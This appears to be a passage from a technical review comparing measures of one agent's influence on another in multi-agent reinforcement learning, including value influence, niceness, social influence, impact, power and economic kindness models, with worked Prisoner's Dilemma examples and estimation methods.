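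**Value influence** is the general formula above, unchanged. Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent can see the full state, the joint action and everyone's rewards. Suppose the recipient's Q-value is 9 if the actor stays and 0 if it leaves. The actor stays in this state with probability 0.9, so the baseline is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is already close to the value of staying. Staying therefore scores only +0.9, while leaving scores −8.1.

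**Niceness** needs less information. Eccles and colleagues study two kinds of agent, selfish learners called innovators and reciprocating agents called imitators. An imitator learns to predict its own return, $G_j$, from the innovator's state $s^i$ and action $a^i$ alone. The niceness of the action is

$$n(s^i,a^i) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_j\mid s^i,a^i\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[G_j\mid s^i\big].$$

If the actor's state contains everything its policy uses, niceness is value influence averaged over whatever that state does not specify. This can include the recipient's action and position, which the formula does not hold fixed. Suppose the actor's state does not show whether the recipient is at the door, and the recipient is there half the time. When the recipient is elsewhere, the switch makes no difference to it. Staying gives the recipient 4.5 on average. The baseline is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the niceness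 of staying is 0.45 whether or not the recipient is at the door.

Eccles and colleagues also need a score for behaviour over many steps, so that an imitator can compare its own niceness with the innovator's. They add up the niceness of past actions and give older ones less weight:

$$N(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,n(s^i_k,a^i_k)$$

The weight $\lambda$, written as $\gamma$ in the paper, discounts the past, not the future. If $\lambda$ is close to 1, an imitator takes a long time to forget an unkind action.

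**Value of Interaction** starts from the recipient's side. Wang and colleagues give each agent its own part of the state, so that $s = (s_i, s_j)$. The baseline takes the recipient's own state and action as given, and averages over all the states the actor might be in and all the actions it might take:

$$VoI_{i\to j} = \mathbb{E}\Big[Q_j(s,\mathbf{a},s_j') - \sum_{s_i^*,\,a_i^*}p(s_i^*,a_i^*\mid s_j,a_j)\,Q_j(s_i^*,s_j,a_i^*,a_j,s_j')\Big]$$

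The outer average is over trajectories, meaning whole courses of play. Both Q-values are also conditioned on the recipient's next state $s_j'$. They include a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states as well as the task reward, because Wang and colleagues wanted agents to help each other explore.

Suppose the actor is holding the switch only one time in five when the recipient tries the door. The term inside the average is then 9 × (1 − 0.2) = 7.2 when the recipient gets through. This is eight times the value influence, because Value of Interaction counts the actor's walk to the switch as well as its staying there. An actor that had waited on the switch for fifty steps would get the same score at the end as one that had just arrived.

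The average of value influence under the actor's own policy is always zero, so Value of Interaction cannot literally be the average of value influence over trajectories, as Zhou and colleagues describe it. In the door example, Value of Interaction is 7.2 when the door is open. It is 0 when the door is shut, because the formula has no term for the room that the recipient could not have reached. The average is therefore 0.2 × 7.2 = 1.44. If the door also opened by accident once in a hundred tries, the negative scores would return and the average would be exactly zero.

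The measure's heavy dependence on a rare accident is a little worrying, but the problem is smaller in practice because agents learn from the score at each step. Wang and colleagues also update the baseline only occasionally, so an actor that starts holding the switch more often earns positive scores until the baseline reflects the change.

Value influence best measures how much an action helped when a program has access to the whole game. Niceness is more useful when the program has access only to the actor's side. Value of Interaction was designed to find places where agents affect each other, and it is better at that than at judging a particular action.

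### An actor's influence on its own return

The same subtraction had an earlier use, in teams whose members share one reward and so have trouble telling which of their actions earned it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this problem with a method called COMA, which they tested on teams of units fighting battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent learns from its own counterfactual advantage:

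$$A^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)$$

As Zhou and colleagues point out, this is the actor's value influence on itself, $i = j$. The Q-value in COMA has no subscript because all agents have the same return. An action that helps the actor therefore helps every other agent equally, so there is no conflict of interests to measure.

In a mixed-motive game, an action can raise the actor's own expected return while lowering the other player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same half-and-half actor, the actor is tempted to defect because defecting always gains it 1 point. Its influence on its own return, $I_{i\to i}$, is therefore −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting. Its influence on the other player, $I_{i\to j}$, is +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so defecting harms that player.

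COMA grew out of an older idea called difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action. The comparison usually takes extra simulation, and it is often unclear what the default should be. Averaging over the agent's own policy avoids choosing a default, but the baseline then shifts whenever the policy changes. Foerster and colleagues show that this does no harm in their method. COMA adjusts the policy in proportion to the gradient $\nabla\pi^i(b\mid s)$, which is the direction in which each action's probability changes, multiplied by that action's advantage. A baseline $B$ that is the same for every action contributes

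$$\sum_b \nabla\pi^i(b\mid s)\,B = B\,\nabla\sum_b\pi^i(b\mid s) = B\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline makes learning less noisy without changing its average direction.

### Value of information

The abbreviation VoI more often stands for value of information, a concept from decision theory that Ronald Howard described in 1966. It is how much more a decision maker can expect with a piece of information than without it. The textbook at artint.info gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. With the original forecast, the best policy has an expected utility of 77. Knowing the weather for certain would raise that to 91, so perfect information is worth 14.

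For a decision $d$, an unknown fact $x$ and a utility $U(d,x)$, the value of learning $x$ first is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_d U(d,x)\big]-\max_d\mathbb{E}_x\big[U(d,x)\big].$$

In the first term, the person can make a different decision for each $x$, while in the second they must make the same decision for every $x$. The difference between the terms is never negative, because a person who learns $x$ can ignore it and make the decision they would have made without it.

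Influence on return has no such guarantee. The recipient follows its current policy in both terms and does not look for a better reply. The actor also changes the recipient's situation, rather than only revealing something about it. If the actor eats the last apple, the recipient can't make up for that by ignoring it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient's best reply is always to defect, but its payoff is still 2 points lower if the actor defects too.

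Having more information never hurts someone deciding alone, but *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that it can hurt when there are several players. For example, if one player has seen the cards and the others know it, they may refuse to bet, which may leave the player who looked worse off than if they hadn't.

### Changing what another agent does

Another way to define influence is by its effect on behaviour. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what other agents do. The social influence reward is

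$$c^i = \sum_{j\neq i} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j\mid a^i,s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_b p(a^j\mid b,s^j)\,p(b\mid s^j)\Big].$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of the recipient's actions given the action the actor took. The second averages those probabilities over the actions the actor could have taken instead. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. The baseline resembles the one for influence on return, but it averages the recipient's policy instead of its Q-value.

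Suppose the recipient must go left or right, and one of the two ways has an apple worth 1. The actor knows which, and can give one of two signals. After signal A, the recipient goes left with probability 0.9, and after signal B, with probability 0.1. If the actor uses the signals equally often, the average probability of going left is 0.5. The social influence of signal A is then

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37,$$

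wherever the apple is. Influence on return does depend on where the apple is. Signal A scores 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 if the apple is on the left, and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 if it is on the right. So an actor that misleads the recipient earns the same social influence reward as one that helps it. (A recipient free to choose its reply afresh could learn to do the opposite of what a reliably misleading signal suggests, so the signal would still have a positive value of information.)

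An action can also help the recipient a lot without any social influence. In the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, the players move at the same time, so the actor's choice can't affect the recipient's. Cooperating therefore has zero social influence, although it gives the recipient 2 points more than defecting would.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence each other in non-cooperative ways. In their experiments, though, rewarding influence led to more cooperation, and agents trained with this reward earned more as a group in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one game of Cleanup, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movements that there was an apple beyond the neighbour's field of view.

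The case for the reward is stronger when agents influence each other only through messages, because a listener that learns from its own reward has no reason to act on messages that don't help it. Across 100 training runs with different settings, agents that responded more to messages tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but better-trained agents might be better at both listening and finding apples. Jaques and colleagues caution that agents might benefit from lying if they met only once, because listeners would have no later chance to ignore the liar.

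Measures of how much an agent changes another's movements have the same blind spot. Before turning to Value of Interaction, Wang and colleagues defined a reward that depends on how much the actor changes the probability of the recipient's next state:

$$\log\frac{p(s_j'\mid s,\mathbf{a})}{p(s_j'\mid s_j,a_j)}$$

In the door example, the recipient's chance of getting through rises from 0.2 to 1 when the actor stands on the switch, so the reward is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. The reward would be the same if the room behind the door were worth nothing to the recipient, but Value of Interaction would fall from 7.2 to 0.

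Social influence has the practical advantage that an agent can estimate it by watching what others do, without knowing their rewards. But in their conclusion, Jaques and colleagues propose going further, to a kind of "empathy" in which an agent would simulate how its own actions affect another agent's value function, which is the effect that influence on return measures.

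## What should an action be compared with?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an actor who cooperates nine times out of ten scores +0.2 for cooperating, while one who cooperates one time in ten scores +1.8 for the same move. In both cases the recipient ends up 2 points better off than after a defection, so the scores differ only because of the baseline. Other baselines would give the two actors equal scores, or would make the score measure something other than help.

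### Departures from habit

On-policy scores average to zero in every state. With $B$ for the baseline, the proof takes one line:

$$\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\Big[Q_j\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)-B\Big]=\underbrace{\sum_b\pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q_j\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)}_{=\,B}-\,B\underbrace{\sum_b\pi^i(b\mid s)}_{=\,1}=0.$$

The proof holds for any game, however well or badly the actor treats the recipient. Niceness has the same property, because averaging $\mathbb{E}[G_j\mid s^i,a^i]$ over the actor's actions gives $\mathbb{E}[G_j\mid s^i]$. The expected score at each step is zero whatever has happened before, so the expected total over a whole episode is also zero.

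The table shows what this means for five actors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each facing a recipient who cooperates.

| Actor's chance of cooperating | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Average score | Recipient's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never happens | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.2 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.1 | +1.8 | −0.2 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 0 | never happens | 0 | 0 | −3 |

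The recipient gets 2 points more per round from the first actor than from the last, but both actors score 0 in every round. The score measures how far an action departs from the actor's usual behavior, so it cannot rank two policies that never vary. A recipient that reciprocated each action in proportion to its score would do the most for a habitual defector that cooperated once, and nothing for a partner that always cooperated.

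### Keeping the baseline still while an agent learns

If the baseline follows every change in the policy, the average is always zero and an agent can't learn anything by trying to raise it. A learning program can avoid this by calculating the baseline from the old policy and keeping it fixed while it adjusts the new one.

Suppose the baseline comes from an actor who cooperated with probability $p$, and the actor now cooperates with probability $q$. The average score becomes

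$$q\cdot 2(1-p)+(1-q)\cdot(-2p)=2(q-p).$$

Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.5 gives an average score of −0.8, which equals the recipient's loss as its payoff drops from −1.2 to −2. As long as the baseline is fixed, each increase in $q$ raises the average score, which gives the agent a learning signal.

The same holds in long games. If only the actor's policy changes, then

$$V_j^{\text{new}}(s_0)-V_j^{\text{old}}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I^{\text{old}}_{i\to j}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

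The scores on the right use the old Q-values and the old baseline, but the actions come from the new policy. The expected score at step $t$ equals the expected value of $r^j_t+\gamma V_j^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})-V_j^{\text{old}}(s_t)$. In the discounted sum of these terms, the value at the end of each step cancels the value at the start of the next, which leaves the new return minus $V_j^{\text{old}}(s_0)$. This is a version of the performance difference lemma. So until the baseline adjusts to the new policy, on-policy scores can measure how much better or worse that policy is for the recipient than the old one.

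Zhou and colleagues update their baseline only every few episodes, partly so that their learning method can treat it as a constant. They also estimate it from several past episodes instead of only the latest. If the baseline immediately followed the opponent's newest policy, the opponent could change its usual behavior to manipulate the baseline.

With a slow baseline, an actor that drops from $p=0.9$ to $p=0.1$ averages −1.6 per round until the baseline catches up. Its average then returns to zero, even if it keeps defecting nine times out of ten. If it later returns to $p=0.9$, it averages +1.6 per round until the baseline catches up again. A slow baseline therefore prolongs the penalty, but if the delay is the same in both directions, the actor recovers the whole penalty by returning to its earlier behaviour. This may partly explain why cooperation oscillates and gifts shrink among some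 trained agents.

### Replacing the actor's habit with something else

The baseline doesn't have to use the actor's own policy. Any set of probabilities $\mu(b\mid s)$ over the actor's options can take its place:

$$Q_j(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,Q_j\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let $m$ be the probability that $\mu$ assigns to cooperation. Cooperating then scores $2(1-m)$, defecting scores $-2m$, and an actor who cooperates with probability $p$ averages $2(p-m)$. For any fixed $m$, an actor who cooperates more often gets a higher average.

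The simplest choice is a uniform baseline, which gives every action the same weight. Here $m$ is one half, so cooperating scores +1 and defecting scores −1, however often the actor chooses each. The actor who cooperates nine times out of ten averages +0.8, and the one who cooperates one time in ten averages −0.8.

A uniform baseline depends on how the game's designer happened to list the actions. Suppose a prisoner can confess in person, by letter or by telephone, with the same result. Three of the four options are now defections, and $m$ falls to one quarter. Staying silent scores +1.5 instead of +1, although it helps the other prisoner just as much as before. Grid games often have this problem. If an agent has eight possible actions and only one of them eats the apple in front of it, the baseline leaves the apple alone seven eighths of the time. Leaving it then earns very little credit,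 even if the agent is hungry and every other agent would have eaten it.

Adding a single absurd option can distort a uniform baseline even more. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, imagine adding a "murder/suicide" option that gives both players −100. If the Prisoner's Dilemma had this option and the recipient cooperated, the uniform baseline would be (−1 − 3 − 100)/3, or about −34.7. Defecting would then score +31.7, so betraying the other prisoner would look like a large favour because the actor could have done something much worse. An on-policy baseline avoids this problem as long as the actor's policy gives the option zero probability.

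At the other extreme, $\mu$ can be a trained cooperative policy, like the one Lerer and Peysakhovich used for their debits. Then $m$ is 1, cooperating scores 0 and defecting scores −2. This is a sensible baseline for detecting defection, but someone has to decide in advance what full cooperation looks like.

#### What the actor will do next

Changing $\mu$ isn't always enough in a game with more than one step. Suppose the actor can cut down the recipient's only apple tree today or tomorrow, and the recipient gets 10 points if the tree survives both days. The actor's policy is to cut it today, or tomorrow if it is still standing. The recipient's Q-value is 0 whether the actor cuts the tree or spares it today, because the actor would cut down a spared tree tomorrow. Cutting the tree today therefore scores 0 no matter which of today's options the baseline includes, and the measure misses the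 harm the actor does.

A proper comparison of two steady policies requires the actor to follow the reference policy in later steps too. If that policy is to spare the tree, sparing it today is worth 10 to the recipient, and cutting it scores −10. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoided the problem by having both simulated players return to their cooperative policies after the first action.

### The best and the worst the actor could do

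Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the actual action out of the comparison. They take the gap between the best and the worst that the actor could do for the recipient, given what everyone else does:

$$U_{i\to j}(s,\mathbf{a})=\max_b Q_j\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)-\min_b Q_j\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)$$

Their name for this is the impact sample. Averaging it over the joint actions that agents choose in one state gives the state impact measurement, and averaging that over all states, weighted by the share of time $d(s)$ that the game spends in each, gives the total impact measurement:

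$$SI_{i\to j}(s)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}}\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s)\,U_{i\to j}(s,\mathbf{a}),\qquad TI_{i\to j}=\sum_s d(s)\,SI_{i\to j}(s)$$

(Pieroth and colleagues work with average reward per step instead of discounted return. Their Q-value adds up how far each future reward is expected to lie above or below the recipient's long-run average.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the impact is 2 however often the actor cooperates. In the maze task, an actor on the switch has an impact of 9 on a recipient trying to get through the door, whether the actor stays or leaves. If the recipient is at the door half the time and the switch makes no difference otherwise, the average impact is 4.5. Pieroth and colleagues introduced the state version because an average like this can hide that all the influence is concentrated in a few states.

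They started by requiring that any measure of influence be positive if the actor's choice can change the recipient's Q-value, and zero otherwise. The average of value influence doesn't meet this requirement because it is zero for all actors. The impact measurements do, provided that every action has some chance of occurring and the game keeps returning to every state.

The measurements are also fairly robust to errors in the Q-values. If no estimated Q-value is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the estimated maximum is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and so is the estimated minimum. The impact can therefore be off by at most twice the largest error:

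$$\big|TI_{i\to j}-\widehat{TI}_{i\to j}\big|\le 2\,\big\|Q_j-\widehat Q_j\big\|_\infty$$

For the state version, only errors in that state matter.

When the actor has no influence, though, these errors don't cancel out, because they can only make the estimated impact too high. Suppose the recipient's Q-value is really 5 whatever the actor does, but the estimates for two actions are 5.1 and 4.9. The estimated impact is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the errors were swapped. A signed score would be slightly too high in one case and slightly too low in the other.

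Pieroth and colleagues saw this in small random games with five agents, five states and two actions per agent. They decided in advance which agents could affect which others, calculated the true impacts and compared them with the learned estimates over 50 runs. The error shrank steadily in all conditions but ended up largest in the games with the fewest connections between agents. The estimates still improved when the agents' policies were also changing, but more slowly.

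They then tried a lopsided version of Coins with three players. The first player could make each of the others lose 2 points by taking their coins, the second could do this only to the third, and the third could do it to nobody. The agents learned to grab every coin they could. The first player's estimated impact was high on all three players, the second's was high on itself and the third but small on the first, and the third's was mostly on itself. The estimates showed who could hurt whom, even though they were made without access to the rules. The remaining estimates weren't exactly zero, because a player can also get in another's way or reach a coin first.

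The impact measurements would help an agent identify whose interests it should watch out for, but they have no sign, so they don't distinguish help from harm. In Coins, a player who left all of the other player's coins alone could have as much impact as one who took them all.

#### The worst case alone

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, compare the recipient's normal prospects with the worst that the actor could do to it in a single step. They call the difference 1-step adversarial power:

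$$\text{power}_{i\to j}(s)=V_j(s)-\min_b\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}\sim\boldsymbol\pi^{-i}}\Big[Q_j\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)\Big]$$

Zhou and colleagues point out that this power is closely related to the lowest value influence among the actor's options, but with the sign reversed, so it is never negative. An actor who cooperates nine times out of ten has a power of 1.8, because defecting would have a value influence of −1.8. An actor who always cooperates has a power of 2, and one who always defects has a power of 0 because it already chooses the action that is worst for the other agent.

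Li and Dennis are interested in how exposed an agent is, and their measure would be a strange one for kindness. In one of their examples, two players get 3 points each if both play openly. Either can attack instead, which leaves an open player with nothing. A player can also defend, which guarantees it 2 points. If an agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the other player's power from its own payoff, playing openly is worth $3-3\lambda$ and defending is worth 2, so it defends when $\lambda$ is above one third.

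They also tested the idea in a cooking game in which two agents share the reward for each soup. The fastest arrangement uses a pot that both cooks can reach, but then one cook can spoil the other's soup with a wrong ingredient. Private pots are safer but further away. With $\lambda=0.25$, training against power cut the reward from about 105 to 94. The other cook's power over the first agent fell from 217 to 86, and over the second from 204 to 77. In a more dangerous version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that lost the agents 100,000 points. When agents were trained only for reward, their average powers over each other were roughly 140,000 and 242,000. Training against power brought both below 140 and reduced the reward by about 10 points.

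Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state, including those that normal play never reaches. If they penalised power only at the start of the game, an agent whose partner had just made a disastrous mistake would have no further reason to be careful, and might rely on that partner more than before.

Measuring power by comparing the actor's options has an odd consequence. If every option takes 10 points from the recipient, the actor counts as having no power over the recipient. The same is true with any baseline built only from the actor's options in the current state. An actor that has entered a state where it can't avoid doing harm gets no blame at that point, so any blame has to be assigned to the earlier action that led there.

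### What a selfish actor would have done

People often call an act cooperative when the person could have done better by acting selfishly. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) base a measure on this idea. They compare an agent's behaviour with the outcome a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar situation, accounting for the other agents' behaviour and only within a chosen span of time and space. They apply the measure to varied behaviours in social dilemmas and predator-prey games.

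To find the best selfish plan, they reduce the game to a decision problem for a single agent. This is possible because, once the other agents' behaviour is given, those agents are part of the actor's surroundings. The problem can then be treated as ordinary reinforcement learning.

One way to apply the idea to single actions is to let $\mu$ choose whatever maximises the actor's own return. A selfish actor defects in the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperating scores +2 and defecting scores 0, however often the actor does either. The murder/suicide option does not change these scores, because no selfish actor would take it. The number of ways to confess does not change them either.

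The result changes if the game repeats and the recipient plays tit-for-tat. With $\gamma=0.96$, a selfish actor does best by cooperating every time, so cooperating scores 0. If the actor defects once and then returns to cooperation, the recipient loses 2 points in the first round and gains back 0.96 by retaliating, so the defection scores −1.04. With this baseline, the actor gets no credit for cooperation that serves its own interest, and defection counts as harm only when it exceeds what self-interest would justify.

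A selfish baseline seems right in some cases. The cooperation detector for the Apple-Pear game tended to credit an agent for taking its own favourite fruit, which it would have done anyway, and a selfish baseline would remove this mistake. But it would also remove credit for help that a recipient might well want to encourage. If tit-for-tat has taught a partner to cooperate, the partner's cooperation now scores zero, and an agent that repaid only positive scores would stop repaying it.

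There may also be more than one selfish action to compare with. Suppose two apples are equally good for the actor, but one is in a dense patch and the other is the last in its patch. Taking the last apple is much worse for everyone else, so the score for taking the one in the dense patch depends on which apple an arbitrary tie-breaking rule selects as the selfish choice.

### Kindness in economics

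Economists faced the same choice of reference point well before the reinforcement-learning work. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, wanted to model people who give something up to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are not. This required a number for how kind a choice is. Let $u_j$ be the recipient's payoff, $a_i$ the actor's choice, and $b_j$ what the actor believes the recipient is doing. The kindness of the choice is

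$$f_i(a_i,b_j)=\frac{u_j(b_j,a_i)-u_j^{e}(b_j)}{u_j^{h}(b_j)-u_j^{\min}(b_j)},\qquad u_j^{e}(b_j)=\frac{u_j^{h}(b_j)+u_j^{l}(b_j)}{2}.$$

Here $u_j^h$ is the most the actor could give the recipient and $u_j^{\min}$ is the least. The reference point $u_j^e$, which Rabin calls the equitable payoff, is halfway between $u_j^h$ and $u_j^l$, the least the actor could give the recipient without being wasteful. An option is wasteful if another option is at least as good for both players and better for one of them. If the actor's choice cannot affect the recipient's payoff, the actor's kindness is zero.

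If the recipient cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, the equitable payoff is −2. Cooperating then has a kindness of (−1 + 2)/2 = +½ and defecting has a kindness of −½, regardless of what the actor usually does.

In Rabin's model, a player cares about both money and kindness:

$$U_i=u_i+f_j\,(1+f_i)$$

Player $i$ raises $U_i$ by being kind to a kind player or unkind to an unkind one. In Rabin's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets $4X$ for mutual cooperation and $X$ for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets $6X$ and the other player gets nothing. Against a cooperator, whose kindness is ½, cooperating is worth $4X+0.75$ and defecting is worth $6X+0.25$. Mutual cooperation can therefore be stable if $X$ is at most one quarter. Above that, the extra money from defecting outweighs the benefit of returning kindness. Mutual defection is stable for any $X$, because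 each player then sees the other as unkind.

Rabin also considers a player who has no choice but to cooperate. That player's kindness is zero, because nobody is grateful for something the other person had to do. Value influence is also zero in this case. But it is zero even for a player who could defect at any time and never does, whereas Rabin's measure gives that player +½ in every round. Value influence doesn't distinguish between the two players because its baseline is on-policy.

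Kindness in Rabin's sense depends on how the actor expects the recipient to behave, while a Q-value depends on how the recipient actually behaves. An actor may make an offer it expects to benefit the recipient, but the recipient may respond in a way that leaves itself worse off. The offer is then kind but has a negative influence on the recipient's return. To reward good intentions, an agent would need a model of its partner's beliefs, which the Q-value does not provide.

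#### Does help count if it pays the helper?

Rabin leaves wasteful options out of the equitable payoff so that a murder/suicide option can't distort it. Adding that option to the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves the equitable payoff at −2. But the option still counts in the denominator, which grows from 2 to 99, so the kindness of cooperating shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.01. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger leave out the division, so in their version cooperating keeps its score of +1.

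Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger disagree with Rabin more seriously about which options are wasteful. Their 2004 paper, *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, had extended Rabin's approach to games in which players move one after the other. Their later paper uses the example of a firm that pays a wage $w$ and a worker who then chooses an effort $e$, each either 0 (low) or 1 (high). The firm gets $2e-w$ and the worker gets $2w-e$.

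Suppose the firm expects the worker to repay a high wage with high effort and a low wage with low effort. A high wage then gives each of them a payoff of 1, and a low wage gives each of them 0. Rabin's rule excludes the low wage from the comparison as wasteful because it leaves both worse off. The equitable payoff is therefore 1, and the high wage has a kindness of zero. The worker has no kindness to repay, so the exchange of high wages for high effort breaks down.

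Rabin's rule also makes kindness change abruptly. If the firm thinks the worker will repay a high wage with probability $p$, a high wage gives the worker an expected $2-p$ and a low wage gives 0. When $p$ is just below ½, the firm expects to lose slightly by paying the high wage, and its kindness, without the division, is about 0.75. When $p$ rises just above ½, the firm expects to gain slightly, and its kindness drops to zero. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find this psychologically implausible. They also point out that we usually still think of friends as kind even though they benefit from the friendship too.

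Their own rule excludes an option only if another one is at least as good for both players whatever the recipient does. The firm might profit from a low wage if the worker made an effort anyway, so the low wage stays in the comparison and the high wage has a kindness of +0.5 when $p=1$. But Isoni and Sugden showed a flaw in this rule with two trust games in which sending money to the other player always benefits the sender. The games differ only in what the other player would get by not returning the favour, which neither player expects. The rule counts sending as kind in the game where that payoff is lower, and as neutral in the other.

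Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger then revised the rule to exclude any option that is worse for the actor than some alternative, whatever the recipient does. Under this rule, sending is neutral in both of those games, because the sender gains whatever the recipient does. Paying a high wage is still kind, because the firm gains only if the worker reciprocates.

This is also a good compromise for reciprocating agents. A purely selfish baseline gives no credit to a partner who cooperates in the hope of getting something back, although that hope is what makes reciprocity work. The revised rule credits an agent for a gift that could go unrewarded, but not for taking its own favourite fruit. Applying the rule to Harvest or Cleanup would be hard, because a program would need the actor's Q-values as well as the recipient's and would have to calculate them for every way the recipient might respond over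 hundreds of steps.

### Baselines compared

The scores below are for the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, with a recipient who cooperates and an actor who cooperates with probability 0.9.

| Baseline | Cooperating | Defecting | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's own policy (value influence) | +0.2 | −1.8 | Departures from the actor's habit | Steady generosity and steady harm |
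| All actions equally | +1 | −1 | Steady help and harm | Which options are realistic; duplicate or absurd actions distort it |
| A cooperative policy | 0 | −2 | Falling short of full cooperation | Cooperation of a kind the designer did not foresee |
| Best minus worst (Pieroth and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | How much the actor could matter | Whether it helps or harms |
| Worst action, for the policy as a whole (Li and Dennis) | 1.8 | 1.8 | Exposure to one failure or betrayal | Possible help; an actor already doing its worst |
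| A selfish actor (single-action version of the idea of Barnett and colleagues) | +2 | 0 | Help beyond self-interest | Help that also pays the helper |
| Equitable payoff, without the division (Rabin; Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger) | +1 | −1 | Intended generosity among sensible options | Help or harm that the actor did not expect |

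## How is the influence estimated, and what must be known?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone can read the recipient's Q-values off the payoff table. In Coins or Cleanup, a program has to estimate them from recorded play. For value influence, the procedure is as follows:

1. Play some games and record the state, everyone's actions and the recipient's reward at every step.
2. Train a neural network to predict the recipient's Q-value from the state and the joint action. The target for each recorded step is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step, $r^j_t+\gamma\,\hat Q_j(s_{t+1},\mathbf{a}_{t+1})$.
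3. Train a second network towards the same Q-values, but blank out the actor's action in its input.
4. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first's.

Step 3 produces an average because a network that minimises squared error predicts the mean value of situations it cannot tell apart. Suppose the records contain ten rounds in which the recipient cooperated, and the actor cooperated in seven of them. The first network learns −1 for the actor's cooperation and −3 for its defection. The second learns the average over the ten rounds, −1.6, so cooperating scores +0.6 and defecting −1.4, which is what the formula gives for $p=0.7$. The shortcut works as long as the other players' moves in a given state give no further information about the actor's move.

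Subtracting one large estimate from another is risky. If the recipient's return is about 100 and losing a coin lowers it by 2, errors of 1% in opposite directions add up to as much as the effect itself. Wang and colleagues therefore preferred to learn the game's transition probabilities and use them to average out the actor's actions explicitly. In their maze with the switches, agents trained this way learned to get each other through the door, while agents trained on the difference between two learned Q-functions did not. Zhou and colleagues did something similar in Coins, where they predicted the immediate reward and the probability of each next state separately. For one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they needed no network and instead counted how often the opponent cooperated at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

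Niceness needs fewer records, and Eccles and colleagues estimate it with TD(λ), a standard method whose targets blend one-step predictions with longer runs of actual reward.

### Frozen copies and old games

The target in step 2 includes the network's own prediction, so every adjustment to the network also changes the target, and errors can compound. The usual remedy is to take that prediction from a target network, a copy that stays frozen for a while. Wang and colleagues found that optimising their measure was unstable without frozen copies, because its average reward, transition probabilities and values all depend on the policies that the agents are changing.

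Zhou and colleagues also train on replayed experience. In Coins, their buffer holds the last four training episodes, for a total of 262,144 steps. Each episode is a batch of 2,048 games of 32 steps. The influence networks also take the time remaining as an input, because the same arrangement of coins is worth more with thirty steps left than with two.

Replay also limits how quickly an opponent can manipulate the baseline. For example, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate nine times out of ten, then switch to one time in ten. If the baseline comes from the latest episode alone, a defection scores −1.8 in the first episode after the switch and only −0.2 in the next. With a four-episode buffer, the recorded rate of cooperation falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so defections score −1.8, −1.4, −1, −0.6 and −0.2 over the first five episodes.

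Zhou and colleagues did not always apply both safeguards. In Coins, they updated the estimates after every episode and relied on the four-episode buffer. In sampled games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the buffer held one episode, and they updated the estimates only after every third episode.

### What the estimate takes for granted

**The actor's state and actions are visible.** In Cleanup, an agent among the apples often cannot see the river. Without a record of who cleaned, a network can learn that apples have become more plentiful, but not which agent was responsible. Eccles and colleagues give their imitators the innovator's states and actions directly. They justify this with evidence that human brains automatically infer what other people see and do, and they leave building such inference into agents to later work. Wang and colleagues need the information only during training, because their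 agents don't use the score afterwards, but an agent that keeps learning to reciprocate needs it the whole time.

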